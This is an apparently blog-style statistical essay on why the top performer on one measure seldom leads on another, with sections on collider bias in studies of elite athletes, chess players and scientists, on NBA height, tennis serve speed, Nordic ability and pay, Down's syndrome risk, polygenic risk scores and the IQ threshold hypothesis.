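Early performance can still matter when two groups of the same size are about 90 per cent different. If two normally distributed measures have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, about 13 per cent of the top 1 per cent on one are also in the top 1 per cent on the other. The same formula makes those groups 93 per cent different.

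The best evidence that early success matters is in the review. In seven samples covering 1.8 million people, the odds of becoming a senior international were 49 times as high for athletes who had been junior internationals as for everyone else. For comparison, a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 gives an odds ratio of about 17 for the top 1 per cent and about 60 for the top 0.1 per cent. Most senior internationals still come from outside the junior elite because more than 99 per cent of young athletes are outside it.

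Güllich and colleagues say that early top performance is not a sensible criterion for choosing whom to train. They are right that an academy that picked junior internationals would miss most future champions, but it would do far better than one that picked young athletes at random. Their finding is a good reason to keep places open for late developers, but it doesn't show that an academy should ignore early results.

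### Does selection explain the reversal?

The claim that the very best adults did worse when young is harder to assess. In chess, the review compared players who ranked in the world's top three between 2015 and 2024 with those who ranked fourth to tenth. The top three had peak ratings 48 Elo points higher on average, but their ratings at age 14 were 62 points lower. In science, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had lower citation rankings early on than 1,595 nominees who did not win. In sport, 508 world-class athletes performed less well in their early years than 420 athletes who peaked at national level.

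Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the review was conditioning on a collider. Michel Nivard argued that it was. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* quotes a passage in which he writes that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and calls the negative slope among elite performers "the mechanical consequence of selection". A reader's comment on The Common Reader explains that someone with a weak early record can enter an elite sample only by doing very well as an adult, while someone with a strong early record can enter with a more moderate adult career.

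The 2026 preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and data from chess and athletics to argue that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of an early advantage, and that the result depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Selection can also create false trade-offs between causes of success, though these may be small. If two unrelated causes each explain a tenth of the variance in adult performance, their correlation among the top 1 per cent of adults is only about −0.10.

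Güllich and colleagues argue that range restriction and regression to the mean can't explain the pattern, since neither would produce a negative association or make the same predictor work in opposite directions for juniors and adults. They are right about range restriction, but their argument doesn't rule out collider bias. Whether collider bias applies depends on how people got into each sample. The table shows how different selection rules affect a population in which early and adult performance have a correlation of 0.5.

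| Who is in the sample | Correlation of early and adult performance |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.50 |
| Top 1% on adult performance | +0.18 |
| Top 1% on early performance, adult performance or both | −0.53 |
| Top 1% on the two added together | −0.55 |

Selecting on adult performance alone weakens the correlation between early and adult performance but does not reverse it. Even if the two measures are not normally distributed, no cutoff on adult performance can make the correlation negative as long as average early performance keeps rising with adult performance. Requiring people to pass a separate cutoff on each measure does not reverse it either, at least in a bivariate normal distribution with a positive ρ. The correlation can reverse only if the selection rule lets strength on one measure make up for weakness on the other.

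Joint selection would also explain why some predictors change direction. If it makes early and adult performance negatively correlated within the sample, anything associated with slow early progress, such as playing several sports, can look like an advantage for adults.

Nivard's explanation fits the chess players least well, because they entered the sample through their adult ranking alone. But chance alone could explain their 62-point gap, since the comparison involves only 15 players from the top three and nine from the ranks below. With groups that small, the gap would be statistically significant only if the players' ratings at age 14 had an SD below about 70 points. That seems unlikely, because some of them were already grandmasters at that age, a title that usually goes with a rating above 2,500, and others were not.

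The Nobel comparison is more exposed to collider bias. Nominators can see a scientist's whole career, so a scientist may be nominated for early work, later work or both. A nominee whose later work was less impressive probably needed a stronger early record. Such compensation can create a negative association, although the published comparison does not show how much of the gap it explains.

The athletes are the most difficult case because the samples are too large for chance to be a likely explanation, and the studies sorted people by their level as seniors, apparently selecting on adult performance alone. But athletes first have to stay in the sport. Youth academies and national squads tend to keep those who do well early, and a slow starter may carry on only if there are clear signs of improvement. Among those who remain, slow starters could then have better prospects than early stars, even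 if early stars have better prospects among all the children who took up the sport. To test this, researchers would have to follow everyone from childhood, including those who quit.

The negative association could also be real without meaning that a slow start helps. Suppose there are two equally large groups of young athletes. Early stars go on to have an average adult performance of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Slow starters average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because their paths are more varied. Above a level of 2, early stars outnumber slow starters by about 16 to 9, but above a level of 4, slow starters outnumber early stars by nearly three to one. Most of the very best adults would then have been slow starters, even though early stars would still do better on average.

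Even an unbiased version of the finding would therefore not be a reason for parents to hold a talented child back. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* accepts that late developers are common at the top, but warns that a negative correlation within an elite sample does not support the claim that early success does harm.

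## Measured cases in sport, income and health

Studies of elites can distort the apparent link between a trait and success, so data on whole populations test the basic explanation better. Such data are scarce in sport but plentiful for pay and disease.

### Height in the NBA

A man's chance of playing in the NBA rises steeply with height. Among American men in their twenties and thirties who are taller than the average player, fewer than one in a hundred are in the NBA. FanSided's *Ranking the best NBA player at every height this season* repeats an estimate that 9 per cent of all men of seven feet or more who have ever lived have played in the league. Nobody has counted the men of that height, so the figure is uncertain, but most of them probably never play in the NBA.

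The bell curve predicts their number poorly. It gives fewer than five American men of that age at 7'1" or taller, yet Sports Illustrated lists 16 players above seven feet for the 2026–27 season, six of them American. Growth disorders and overstated official heights may explain part of the excess. Dividing the number of very tall players by the bell curve's estimate of very tall men therefore overstates such a man's chance of becoming a player.

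The correlation between height and basketball ability among all men is unknown, because most men never play seriously. NBA players' average height, 3.2 SDs above the mean, allows a rough estimate. About one in 100,000 American men of the right age plays in the NBA. If these are the best players, and ability follows a bell curve, they average about 4.5 SDs above the mean in ability. Their expected height in SDs above the mean is their ability in SDs multiplied by the correlation, which implies a correlation of 3.2/4.5, or about 0.7.

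That model also predicts an SD of only about 2.2 inches for players' heights, but the real spread is wider. In 2024–25 the league had 39 players of seven feet or more and 12 of six feet or less, according to Sports Illustrated, which implies an SD of 3 inches or slightly more. That is about the same as among American men, probably because teams need guards as well as centres, and height helps centres more. The weak correlation between height and performance inside the league, which Kell and Wai mentioned, therefore can't come from players being nearly the same height. Selection on ability is a likelier cause, since a short man has to be exceptional at something else to get in. Stephen Curry, for example, is 6'2" and has made more three-point shots than anyone else in the league's history.

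The tallest NBA players have had mixed careers. Sports Illustrated lists nine players in NBA history at 7'5" or taller, and only one of them, Yao Ming, is in the Hall of Fame. Four had lasted three seasons or fewer before one of them, Tacko Fall, returned in 2026. The tallest do better at skills that depend more directly on height. Manute Bol, who shares the height record at 7'7", has the second-highest career average for blocked shots, and Victor Wembanyama led the league in blocks in each of his first three seasons. Nine careers are too few to show whether extreme height also has disadvantages.

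### Serve speed in tennis

The fastest servers in men's tennis have been good players but not the best. The speeds below are from Tennis365's *The 9 fastest men's recorded tennis serves*, except Roger Federer's, which is from Too Many Rackets.

| Player | Fastest serve (km/h) | Where | Best singles ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Groth | 263.4 | Busan, 2012 | 53 |
| Albano Olivetti | 257.5 | Bergamo, 2012 | Outside the top 150 |
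| John Isner | 253.0 | Davis Cup, 2016 | 8 |
| Roger Federer | 230.1 | Halle, 2010 | 1 |

Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal, who also reached number one, are not among the ten fastest servers either.

Three record holders can't establish a correlation, but their rankings are compatible with a moderate one. About 2,000 men hold a world ranking. If serve speed and overall ability had a correlation of 0.5 among them, the fastest server would have about 195 men ahead of him on average. At a correlation of 0.3, he would have about 450. (A career-best ranking is more flattering than a ranking on an ordinary day, so the comparison is loose.)

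Part of the gap may be due to measurement error. The men's tour does not recognise Groth's record, because organisers of second-tier events like the one in Busan do not calibrate their radar guns strictly. The highest reading from many guns will tend to come from one that reads high. Selection may also weaken the link among professionals, since a man with a very fast serve can turn professional with a weaker return and slower movement. Great height could produce the same pattern even without selection, if it helps a player to serve but makes it harder to move.

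### Ability and pay in the Nordic countries

For decades, the Nordic armies tested the cognitive ability of nearly every young man, and tax registers later recorded what those men earned. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) used these records for 59,000 Swedish men in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 per cent, according to Linköping University (2023).

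*Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) uses test scores from when the men were 18 or 19 and wages from 11 years centred on the age of 40. The top 1 per cent contains only about 590 men, so their average score has a standard error of roughly 0.03 SD, and a slight dip could be chance. Chance could not explain the plateau, because with a straight-line relationship and a correlation of 0.4, men in the top percentile of pay should score more than half an SD higher than men at the 90th percentile.

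Keuschnigg and colleagues expected cognitive ability to level off among top earners, because they thought family background and luck decide who gets the very best jobs. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* traces part of the idea to a simulation by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. In their model, people with different levels of skill make repeated attempts, and each success makes the next more likely. Highly skilled people succeed often but are rare, and luck can add little to their results. Moderately skilled people are far more numerous, and the luckiest of them overtake the highly skilled. As a result, the most successful people have less skill, on average, than people who are somewhat less successful.

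Finland does not show the same plateau as Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, studied Finnish conscripts born between 1962 and 1974, with 336,000 men in the strictest sample, and measured earnings at the same ages. The two countries look very similar below the top tenth of earners. Above it, average ability in Finland rises increasingly steeply. About 29 per cent of Finnish men in the top percentile of earnings scored in the highest of the test's nine bands, whereas in Sweden that share falls steeply above the 97th percentile.

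*Steeper at the Top*, a later study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö, extended the comparison to Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country. Its abstract, quoted in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports nearly the same pattern in both. The top percentile of earners scored about 1 SD higher than median earners. Almost none of the top earners scored very low, but some high scorers earned very little.

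In Finland, men at the 80th, 90th and top percentiles of earnings had average test percentiles of about 60, 68 and 80. This steepening doesn't by itself show that ability matters more at the top, because a constant relationship also produces it. A bivariate normal distribution with ρ = 0.42 gives about 60, 65 and 80. The curve bends upwards because each percentile spans fewer standard deviations near the middle of the distribution than at the ends. Moving from the 80th to the 90th percentile takes less than half an SD, while moving from the 90th to the average of the top percentile takes about 1.4.

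The overlap at the top is about what such a distribution implies. Finns in the top percentile on the test were among the country's top 1 per cent of wage earners in 11 per cent of the years studied. With the same ρ, the distribution implies about 9 per cent, although the comparison is rough because the national top 1 per cent includes women and people of all ages.

The Finnish data differ in one respect from a bivariate normal distribution, which has the same spread of ability at every level of pay. The middle half of Finnish scores covers 1.5 SDs among lower earners but only 0.9 SDs among top earners. The limited number of questions on the test may squeeze the highest scores together, and employers in well-paid fields may also turn low scorers away.

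### Two curves from the same data

The Swedish plateau describes average ability at a given level of pay, E[V | S]. The financial benefit of extra ability depends on a different curve, average pay at a given level of ability, E[S | V]. That curve can keep rising when the first is flat, so the plateau does not prove that extra ability stops increasing pay.

Suppose pay, on a suitable scale, is the sum of ability and luck, S = V + E, and luck is independent of ability. Average pay then rises by one unit for each SD of ability, at every level, whatever the distribution of luck. But average ability at a given level of pay depends on how often extreme luck occurs. The table compares normally distributed luck with Laplace-distributed luck, which has the same SD but heavier tails. In both columns, the correlation between ability and pay is 0.58, which is higher than the Nordic figures suggest.

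| Percentile of pay | Average ability with normal luck (SD) | Average ability with Laplace luck (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 80th | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 90th | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 95th | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 99th | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 99.9th | 1.78 | 1.00 |

The Laplace column resembles the Swedish result, with ability levelling off at +1 SD, even though an extra SD of ability adds as much to pay at the top as anywhere else. A luck distribution with even heavier tails would also produce the small dip in ability among the highest earners.

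Other Swedish research suggests that the second curve keeps rising. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes an analysis of Swedish enlistees by Lindqvist and colleagues, in which earnings rose most steeply among the lowest scorers and at similar rates in all the other groups. In Finland, Terviö found that average earnings rose across the whole range of test scores, and slightly more steeply at the top. Keuschnigg and colleagues have good grounds to say that very high pay is not a sign of very high ability in their sample, but their result does not show what a very able person gains from being even more able, which is covered in the next section.

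### Why Sweden might differ

The test's ceiling can't fully explain the Swedish result, because it wouldn't cause fewer of the best-paid Swedes to reach the top band. *The Long-Term Cognitive and Socioeconomic Consequences of Birth Intervals* explains that the Swedish army put scores on a nine-point scale with a mean of 5 and an SD of 2, so the scale cannot separate a very able man from an exceptional one. But the Finnish army also used nine bands, and Terviö got almost the same rising curve from the bands as from finer scores.

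Terviö considered several other explanations. Sweden and Finland may draw the line between earnings and capital income differently, and business owners often have reason to take their earnings as capital income. However, leaving out entrepreneurial income made little difference in Finland. Some future top earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test, but there is no direct evidence of this. The Finnish statistics office also replaced every wage in the top percentile with that group's median, which could hide a dip among the highest-paid Finns but not a plateau that starts at the 90th percentile.

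The blog post *IQ & Income* suggests that career stage resolves the conflict between the Swedish and Finnish results. In the Swedish data, average ability still rises with pay among top earners 20 years into their careers, while the curve is closest to flat 10 years in. This is a useful clue, but the main Swedish results centre on age 40, as the Finnish ones do.

How Keuschnigg and colleagues chose their sample may matter more. Sweden has nearly twice Finland's population, yet their Swedish sample is less than a fifth the size of Terviö's Finnish one. They included only men who joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003 and whose wages they could follow for all 11 years. Those rules could have flattened the curve if they left out many able high earners, but nobody seems to have tested this. The rising curve is the better guess for the region as a whole because it was found in two countries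 and among about 700,000 men, though the Swedish plateau remains unexplained.

### Many people at small risk

In medicine, the group at greatest risk often contains only a small share of the eventual patients, because many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose built a theory of prevention on this observation in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), and illustrated it with Down's syndrome and the mother's age.

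| Mother's age | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of all births | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78% | 51% |
| 30–34 | 1.3 | 16% | 20% |
| 35–39 | 3.7 | 5% | 16% |
| 40–44 | 13.1 | 0.95% | 11% |
| 45 and over | 34.6 | 0.05% | 2% |

The risk for the oldest mothers was about 50 times the risk for the youngest group, but the youngest group had more than 1,500 times as many births. Lewis's toy model of wealth involves the same kind of count. Half the cases come from mothers under 30 even though the risk rises faster as mothers get older, so the result does not depend on the effect of age being weak or fading at the extreme.

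Rose concluded that a programme for high-risk people alone will often miss most cases of a disease, and that slightly reducing everyone's risk may prevent more of them. The drawback, which he called the prevention paradox, is that a measure with a large benefit for the population offers little to each participant.

The argument depends on how many people are at each level of risk. Smokers are a minority in most countries but account for most lung cancer, because smoking raises the risk so much and so many people smoke. Even for Down's syndrome, older mothers account for a larger share of cases when people have children later. In many rich countries today, the pattern is closer to 40 per cent of mothers being under 30 and a quarter being 35 or over. If the risks at each age stayed the same, mothers under 30 would then account for about one case in eight, and mothers of 35 or over for about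 two thirds.

### Polygenic risk scores

A polygenic risk score adds up many small genetic differences, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a disease. Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, assessed 926 such scores for 310 diseases. They set each cutoff so that 5 per cent of people who stay healthy would test positive, then calculated what percentage of future patients would test positive. The median was 11 per cent, so a typical score would miss 89 per cent of future patients.

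For coronary artery disease, the median was 12 per cent. Among 50-year-olds, about one in 20 of whom develop the disease within ten years, false alarms would outnumber correct warnings by about eight to one. The top 2.5 per cent of scores would contain 7 per cent of coronary cases and 6 per cent of breast cancer cases. A stricter cutoff selects people at higher average risk but misses even more future patients. If only 1 per cent of healthy people tested positive for coronary risk, the test would find 3 per cent of future patients.

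To calculate these figures, Hingorani and colleagues assumed that scores follow bell curves with the same SD but different averages among future patients and everyone else. A detection rate of 12 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 0.47 SD between the averages. Each extra SD of score then multiplies the odds of disease by e^0.47, or about 1.6, at every level of the score. If underlying susceptibility also follows a bell curve, and the most susceptible 5 per cent of people develop the disease, the correlation between susceptibility and score is only about 0.2. Detecting half of future patients with the same rate of false alarms would require a gap of 1.64 SDs, with each SD of score multiplying the odds by about five.

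Gil McVean, a co-founder of Genomics plc, which develops polygenic risk scores, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on polygenic risk scores* that the scores are not diagnostic tests. He argued that they provide information about risk before screening and early diagnosis, and that researchers have not held existing risk tools to the standards of a diagnostic test. He has a commercial interest, but the distinction is sound, because a score that misses most patients can still help doctors decide whom to screen first. Hingorani and colleagues' figures mainly undermine the hope that screening only high scorers will catch most of the disease.

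A newer British study tried that kind of targeting for prostate cancer, offering screening to men in the top tenth of genetic risk. HealthDay reported that 187 participants had cancer, 103 of them with cancer of intermediate or higher risk. The usual British pathway would have missed 74 of the 103. This is good evidence that targeted screening finds cancers doctors would otherwise miss, but the share of all prostate cancers that occurs in the top tenth cannot be determined from the study, because the researchers did not screen the other nine tenths. If the score were as informative as the typical one for coronary disease, about a fifth of cases would occur in the top tenth.

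### Clean and blurred examples

The health cases are the clearest, because the data cover people at every level of risk and the risk keeps rising to the top. Rose's table gives direct counts, while the polygenic shares assume bell curves. The Finnish and Norwegian pay data are the next clearest. A constant correlation of about 0.4 reproduces most of the upper half of the Finnish curve, though not the narrower spread of ability among the best paid.

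Sweden is a poor example of the basic account because average ability there stops rising with pay, and neither the test's ceiling nor a normal distribution explains why. The tennis records cover only professionals, and some come from unreliable radar guns. In basketball, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from other talents and how much, if any, from a real disadvantage of extreme height, because players are selected on ability and each position has different demands.

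## Whether more ability stops mattering at the top

The Swedish pay data did not settle whether a very able person would achieve more with even more ability. The threshold hypothesis is that more intelligence helps only up to some level, usually an IQ of about 120. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so 120 is 1.33 SDs above average, and about one person in 11 scores higher.

The strict form of the threshold hypothesis is that the expected outcome rises with IQ up to a threshold and stays constant above it. Researchers often accept a looser form, in which the expected outcome keeps rising above the threshold, but more slowly. Since ability still helps in the looser form, evidence for it is no reason to ignore differences among the very able.

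### Careers and creativity

The better-known version is about careers. Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* describes it as widespread but apparently false. Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* helped popularize it. According to Shortform's *The 25 Cognitive Biases*, Gladwell argues that once people are smart enough, opportunity plays a larger role in how far they go.

Supporters often cite the psychologist Lewis Terman, who in 1921 began a study that followed 1,528 gifted children into adulthood. He selected roughly the top 1 per cent, with a cutoff just below an IQ of 140, according to Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001). None of the children won a Nobel Prize. *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold* (Warne, Larsen and Clark, 2020) recounts that Terman's team screened two boys who later won one, the physicists William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, but rejected them because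 their scores were too low. According to an article in Nautilus, two other laureates, James Watson and Richard Feynman, scored too low to join Mensa, a society for people with IQ scores in the top 2 per cent.

The version about creativity goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford. In 1967 he wrote that a high IQ was almost a necessary condition for doing well on tests of divergent thinking, but not a sufficient one. These tests ask people for many different ideas, such as uses for an umbrella. If Guilford was right, a scatterplot of the two scores should look like a triangle, because people with low IQs all do poorly while people with high IQs may do well or badly. Average creativity can still rise steadily across the whole range of IQ in such a plot.

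Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, describe how later researchers turned this remark into the claim that the correlation weakens or disappears above a threshold. Guilford rejected that claim. He and his colleague Christensen found triangular plots for 20 of 25 tests of verbal ideas, but no break in the line of averages.

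### How a constant benefit can look like a threshold

Suppose IQ and achievement follow a bivariate normal distribution with ρ = 0.5, so every extra IQ point adds the same amount to expected achievement. The table shows how many of the 100 highest achievers in a population of one million come from each IQ group.

| IQ | People | Top achievers | Chance of being a top achiever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 120 | 909,000 | 23 | 1 in 40,000 |
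| 120–135 | 81,000 | 43 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 135–150 | 9,400 | 28 | 1 in 330 |
| Above 150 | 430 | 6 | 1 in 70 |

People with an IQ above 150 are almost five times as likely to be top achievers as people between 135 and 150. Someone who studied only the 100 top achievers could easily miss this. They would find that 77 had an IQ above 120 but only six had one above 150, and might naturally conclude that a person needs about 120 and no more. Selecting everyone above 135, about the top 1 per cent, would miss 66 of the 100.

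Nobel Prizes are so rare that Terman's study would probably have contained no laureates even if ability mattered a great deal. If one person in a million wins a Nobel Prize, and the children in Terman's group were a hundred times as likely to win one, the expected number of laureates among the 1,528 children would be 0.15, and the chance of having none would be about 86 per cent.

Childhood IQ scores also regress to the mean by adulthood. Gwern applies this to Hunter College Elementary School in New York, which selected its pupils in kindergarten. Their average IQ of 157 at that age implies an adult average of only about 133. The children Terman selected were probably less exceptional as adults than their scores suggested, and some of those he rejected were probably more able than their scores suggested.

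### Differences within the top 1 per cent

Testing the claim about careers properly requires people who differ in ability above the supposed threshold. Few of Terman's subjects were far above his cutoff, and Leta Hollingworth's early study of profoundly gifted children followed only 12. The psychologist Julian Stanley later founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), partly because Terman had missed Shockley and Alvarez. According to Nature (2016), it was at first open to young adolescents who scored in the top 1 per cent on university entrance exams.

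SMPY could measure differences among very able children because it gave them the SAT, a test for 17- and 18-year-olds, at 13 or younger. At that age, a score of 500 out of 800 on the mathematics part marked the top 1 in 200, and 700 marked the top 1 in 10,000. By 17, nearly all of these children would have scored close to the maximum, and their scores would no longer have shown the differences between them. Benbow (2009) points out that the top 1 per cent covers IQs from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range. But on a bell curve, half of the people in the top 1 per cent are within about four points of the cutoff.

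*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) divides more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1 per cent, into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores, and compares their outcomes over 25 years after the test. The outcomes were a doctorate, a refereed publication in science or technology, a literary publication, a patent, and an income in the top 5 per cent of Americans. People in the top quarter were much more likely to achieve these than people in the bottom quarter, who still did far better than the general population.

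Sample size matters because even a steady benefit from ability produces only a modest gap in achievement within so narrow a group. On a bell curve, the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 per cent differ by about 11 IQ points on average. If ability has a constant correlation of 0.4 with achievement, an outcome that 1 per cent of the population reaches should be reached by about 12 per cent of the top quarter and 7 per cent of the bottom quarter, an odds ratio of about 1.9. In a sample of 2,300, that is roughly 69 people in the top quarter and 38 in the bottom. In a sample of 200, it is only six and three, so a researcher could easily conclude that ability had stopped mattering.

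Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, asked whether the highest scorers did better only because they earned higher degrees. They followed 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent for more than 25 years and grouped them by their final degree: bachelor's, master's or doctorate. Within each group, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the mathematics score earned by age 13.

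Two samples of even more exceptional children, 320 from SMPY and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University, had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning. Lubinski and Benbow report that 44 per cent of the SMPY group and 37 per cent of the Duke group earned doctorates. A threshold at an IQ of 120 cannot explain these rates by itself. About 9 per cent of people have an IQ above 120, and under 2 per cent of Americans earn a doctorate. If everyone above 120 had the same chance of earning one, that chance could be at most 2/9, or 22 per cent, even if nobody below 120 ever did. If 3 per cent of Americans earned doctorates, the limit would still be only 33 per cent. The evidence from patents is less decisive. The same calculation gives a limit of 11 per cent, and the observed rates were 15 per cent for SMPY and 9 per cent for Duke.

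Even at this level, two people with the same total ability score can have quite different prospects in a given field. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, conclude that ability level predicts how much people achieve, while the balance of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts the field in which they achieve it. In one SMPY sample of 563 people, 160 had a patent or a refereed publication by age 48. Mathematics and verbal scores explained 10.5 per cent of the variance in which kind of creative work they had produced, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18 per cent.

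### Can anyone be too intelligent?

SMPY followed only gifted people, so it cannot show what happens around an IQ of 120. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested the idea that more ability is useless or even harmful above an IQ of 100 or 120. They used four representative studies, the earliest from 1957, that followed a total of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Ability in youth was positively associated with most later outcomes in education, work, health and social life. The relationships were either fairly linear or close to zero, and almost none curved enough to matter in practice.

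In a representative sample of this size, about 4,400 people should have an IQ above 120, enough to reveal a general plateau there, but only about 480 should be in the top 1 per cent. Brown and colleagues' study therefore covers the usual threshold, and SMPY covers the range far above it.

### What defenders can still argue

The SMPY results are correlations, and defenders of a threshold can reasonably object that ability may not have caused the success. A 12-year-old who scores 700 on the SAT probably also works hard, and may have parents who noticed the talent early and could afford to encourage it. The researchers added to these advantages, since Stanley wanted to nurture talented children as well as study them. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough educational support makes exceptional careers more likely. If the highest scorers had more drive and more help, those explain part of the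 gap between the quarters.

Comparing people with the same degree removes only some of this confounding. It can also hide an effect of ability, because a degree is a collider, like a place on a physics programme in the GRE dispute. Park and colleagues still found an effect of ability among people with the same degree, which makes their result more persuasive than a simple comparison of quarters.

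Another objection is that several of the outcomes are credentials. American universities have long used tests to choose doctoral students, so high scorers might earn more doctorates even if their extra ability did nothing for their work. This is less of a problem for patents and publications, but a person is counted for having just one, and a single patent may be for a minor invention. The data support a claim about successful professional careers much better than a claim about genius.

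A test with a low ceiling can make the benefits of ability seem to level off when they don't, which probably explains some of the older evidence for a threshold. But the SAT has a ceiling too, and some SMPY participants reached it before they were 13. The study therefore provides little evidence about differences beyond roughly the top 1 in 10,000, and the benefits could stop somewhere above that.

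In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13 with 586 graduate students at top American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s the two groups were about equally successful. The graduate students had already shown that they could and would do advanced scientific work, which a childhood test cannot measure. Their success is consistent with the idea that drive can make up for somewhat less ability, but it does not show that more ability would not have helped them.

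### Looking for a break in creativity

The research on creativity is more divided. Weiss and colleagues list nine earlier studies, of which five found a threshold and four did not. The thresholds ranged from an IQ of 85 to 120, and whether researchers found one depended largely on their method.

The traditional method is to split a sample at an IQ of 120 and compare the correlations on either side. Range restriction alone makes the upper correlation smaller. If the relationship is linear throughout, with an overall correlation of 0.25, the correlation will be about 0.21 below 120 and 0.10 above it, so this method can suggest a threshold where none exists.

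A newer method, segmented regression, fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint estimated from the data. Emanuel Jauk and colleagues used it in 2013 on 297 adults in the best-known study in favour of a threshold. They found a break at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas, and at 100 or 120 for original ideas, depending on how strict the criterion was. They found none for self-reported creative achievement. A study of 568 Chinese children, *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, also found breaks, at about 109 and 117.

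Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, suspected that uninterested participants could produce such breaks. Someone who takes part only for the money may do badly on every test. Jauk and colleagues recruited participants through a newspaper and a university mailing list, yet a few scored around 60 on the IQ test.

Sorjonen and colleagues simulated the effect of effort by giving people a true IQ and a true creativity score, then multiplying both of each person's scores by the same number between 0 and 1. In one example with 400 people, the true scores were essentially uncorrelated, but the multiplied scores had a significant break at an IQ of 120, with a correlation of 0.32 below it and −0.09 above. A shared scale factor also makes extremes coincide in a Student t distribution, but low effort can only pull scores down, so here only the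 low extremes coincide. Differences in effort may also explain why Jauk and colleagues found no threshold for creative achievement, since reporting past work takes less effort than inventing uses for a hairdryer.

Weiss and colleagues looked for a break in two further samples, of 456 and 438 people, using segmented regression and two other methods. They found none and recommended abandoning the threshold, but their data are too limited to justify that. Only 47 people in one sample and 43 in the other scored above the equivalent of an IQ of 120. With so few people, the estimated change in slope at 120 has a standard error of nearly 0.3 SD of creativity per SD of IQ. The overall slopes were only about 0.2 and 0.3, so the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish reliably between a steady rise and a complete plateau.

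Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) studied far more high scorers in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*. They tested 9,358 students with an average IQ of about 120 in a Hong Kong enrichment programme, and counted the uses each student could think of for an everyday object. The average was 11.6. The relationship between IQ and the number of uses did not change significantly at an IQ of 120. The best-fitting single breakpoint was 102. Ten more IQ points went with about one more use below 102 and about 0.3 more above it.

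The evidence for the break at 102 is weaker than the large sample suggests. On the main criterion Chiang and colleagues used to compare models, the model with one break beat a straight line by about two points, though they treat a difference of six to ten as strong evidence. If scores followed a bell curve, only about a tenth of the students scored below 102. Low effort could also have produced part of the steeper slope there. The break fell with age, from about 110 among children under ten to about 95 in late adolescence. Even if the break is real, it supports only the looser form of the hypothesis, because the number of ideas kept rising at scores above it.

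Meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, find weak positive relationships overall. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 112 studies of 34,610 people and found a correlation of 0.25. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of 0.16 across 30 studies, with a stronger relationship in science than in the arts. *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Divergent Thinking in Gifted and Nongifted Students* (2026) found a larger difference between the two groups in Eastern and other non-Western cultures than in Western ones. This comparison can't locate a threshold, however, because the supposed threshold lies between the groups.

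When correlations are this low, it is especially easy to see a threshold that isn't there. With a constant correlation of 0.16, the top 1 per cent in creative achievement would have an average IQ of only about 106, and about 82 per cent of them would be below 120. A weak, steady relationship would therefore produce many highly creative people with fairly ordinary IQs.

The evidence contradicts the strict claim that intelligence stops mattering for career success above an IQ of 120. The representative studies show no general plateau there, and early test scores continue to predict success far above it, although drive and opportunity probably account for some of the difference. The same strict claim about creativity has little support, since the largest study found no break at 120 and creativity still rising with intelligence above it. Extra intelligence may add less to the number of ideas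 people produce once they are of about average intelligence, but low effort on the tests could produce the same pattern.

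## Telling a constant relationship from one that changes at the extremes

The disputes about intelligence were about the shape of the curve that plots the average outcome at each level of ability. The same kind of curve distinguishes two explanations for why the leader on one measure falls short on another. In general terms, the curve is m(x), the average Y among cases with X = x. If the relationship is constant, m(x) is a straight line, and the leader on X misses first place on Y only because of the scatter around that line. If the relationship changes, m(x) flattens, turns down or jumps at high values of X.

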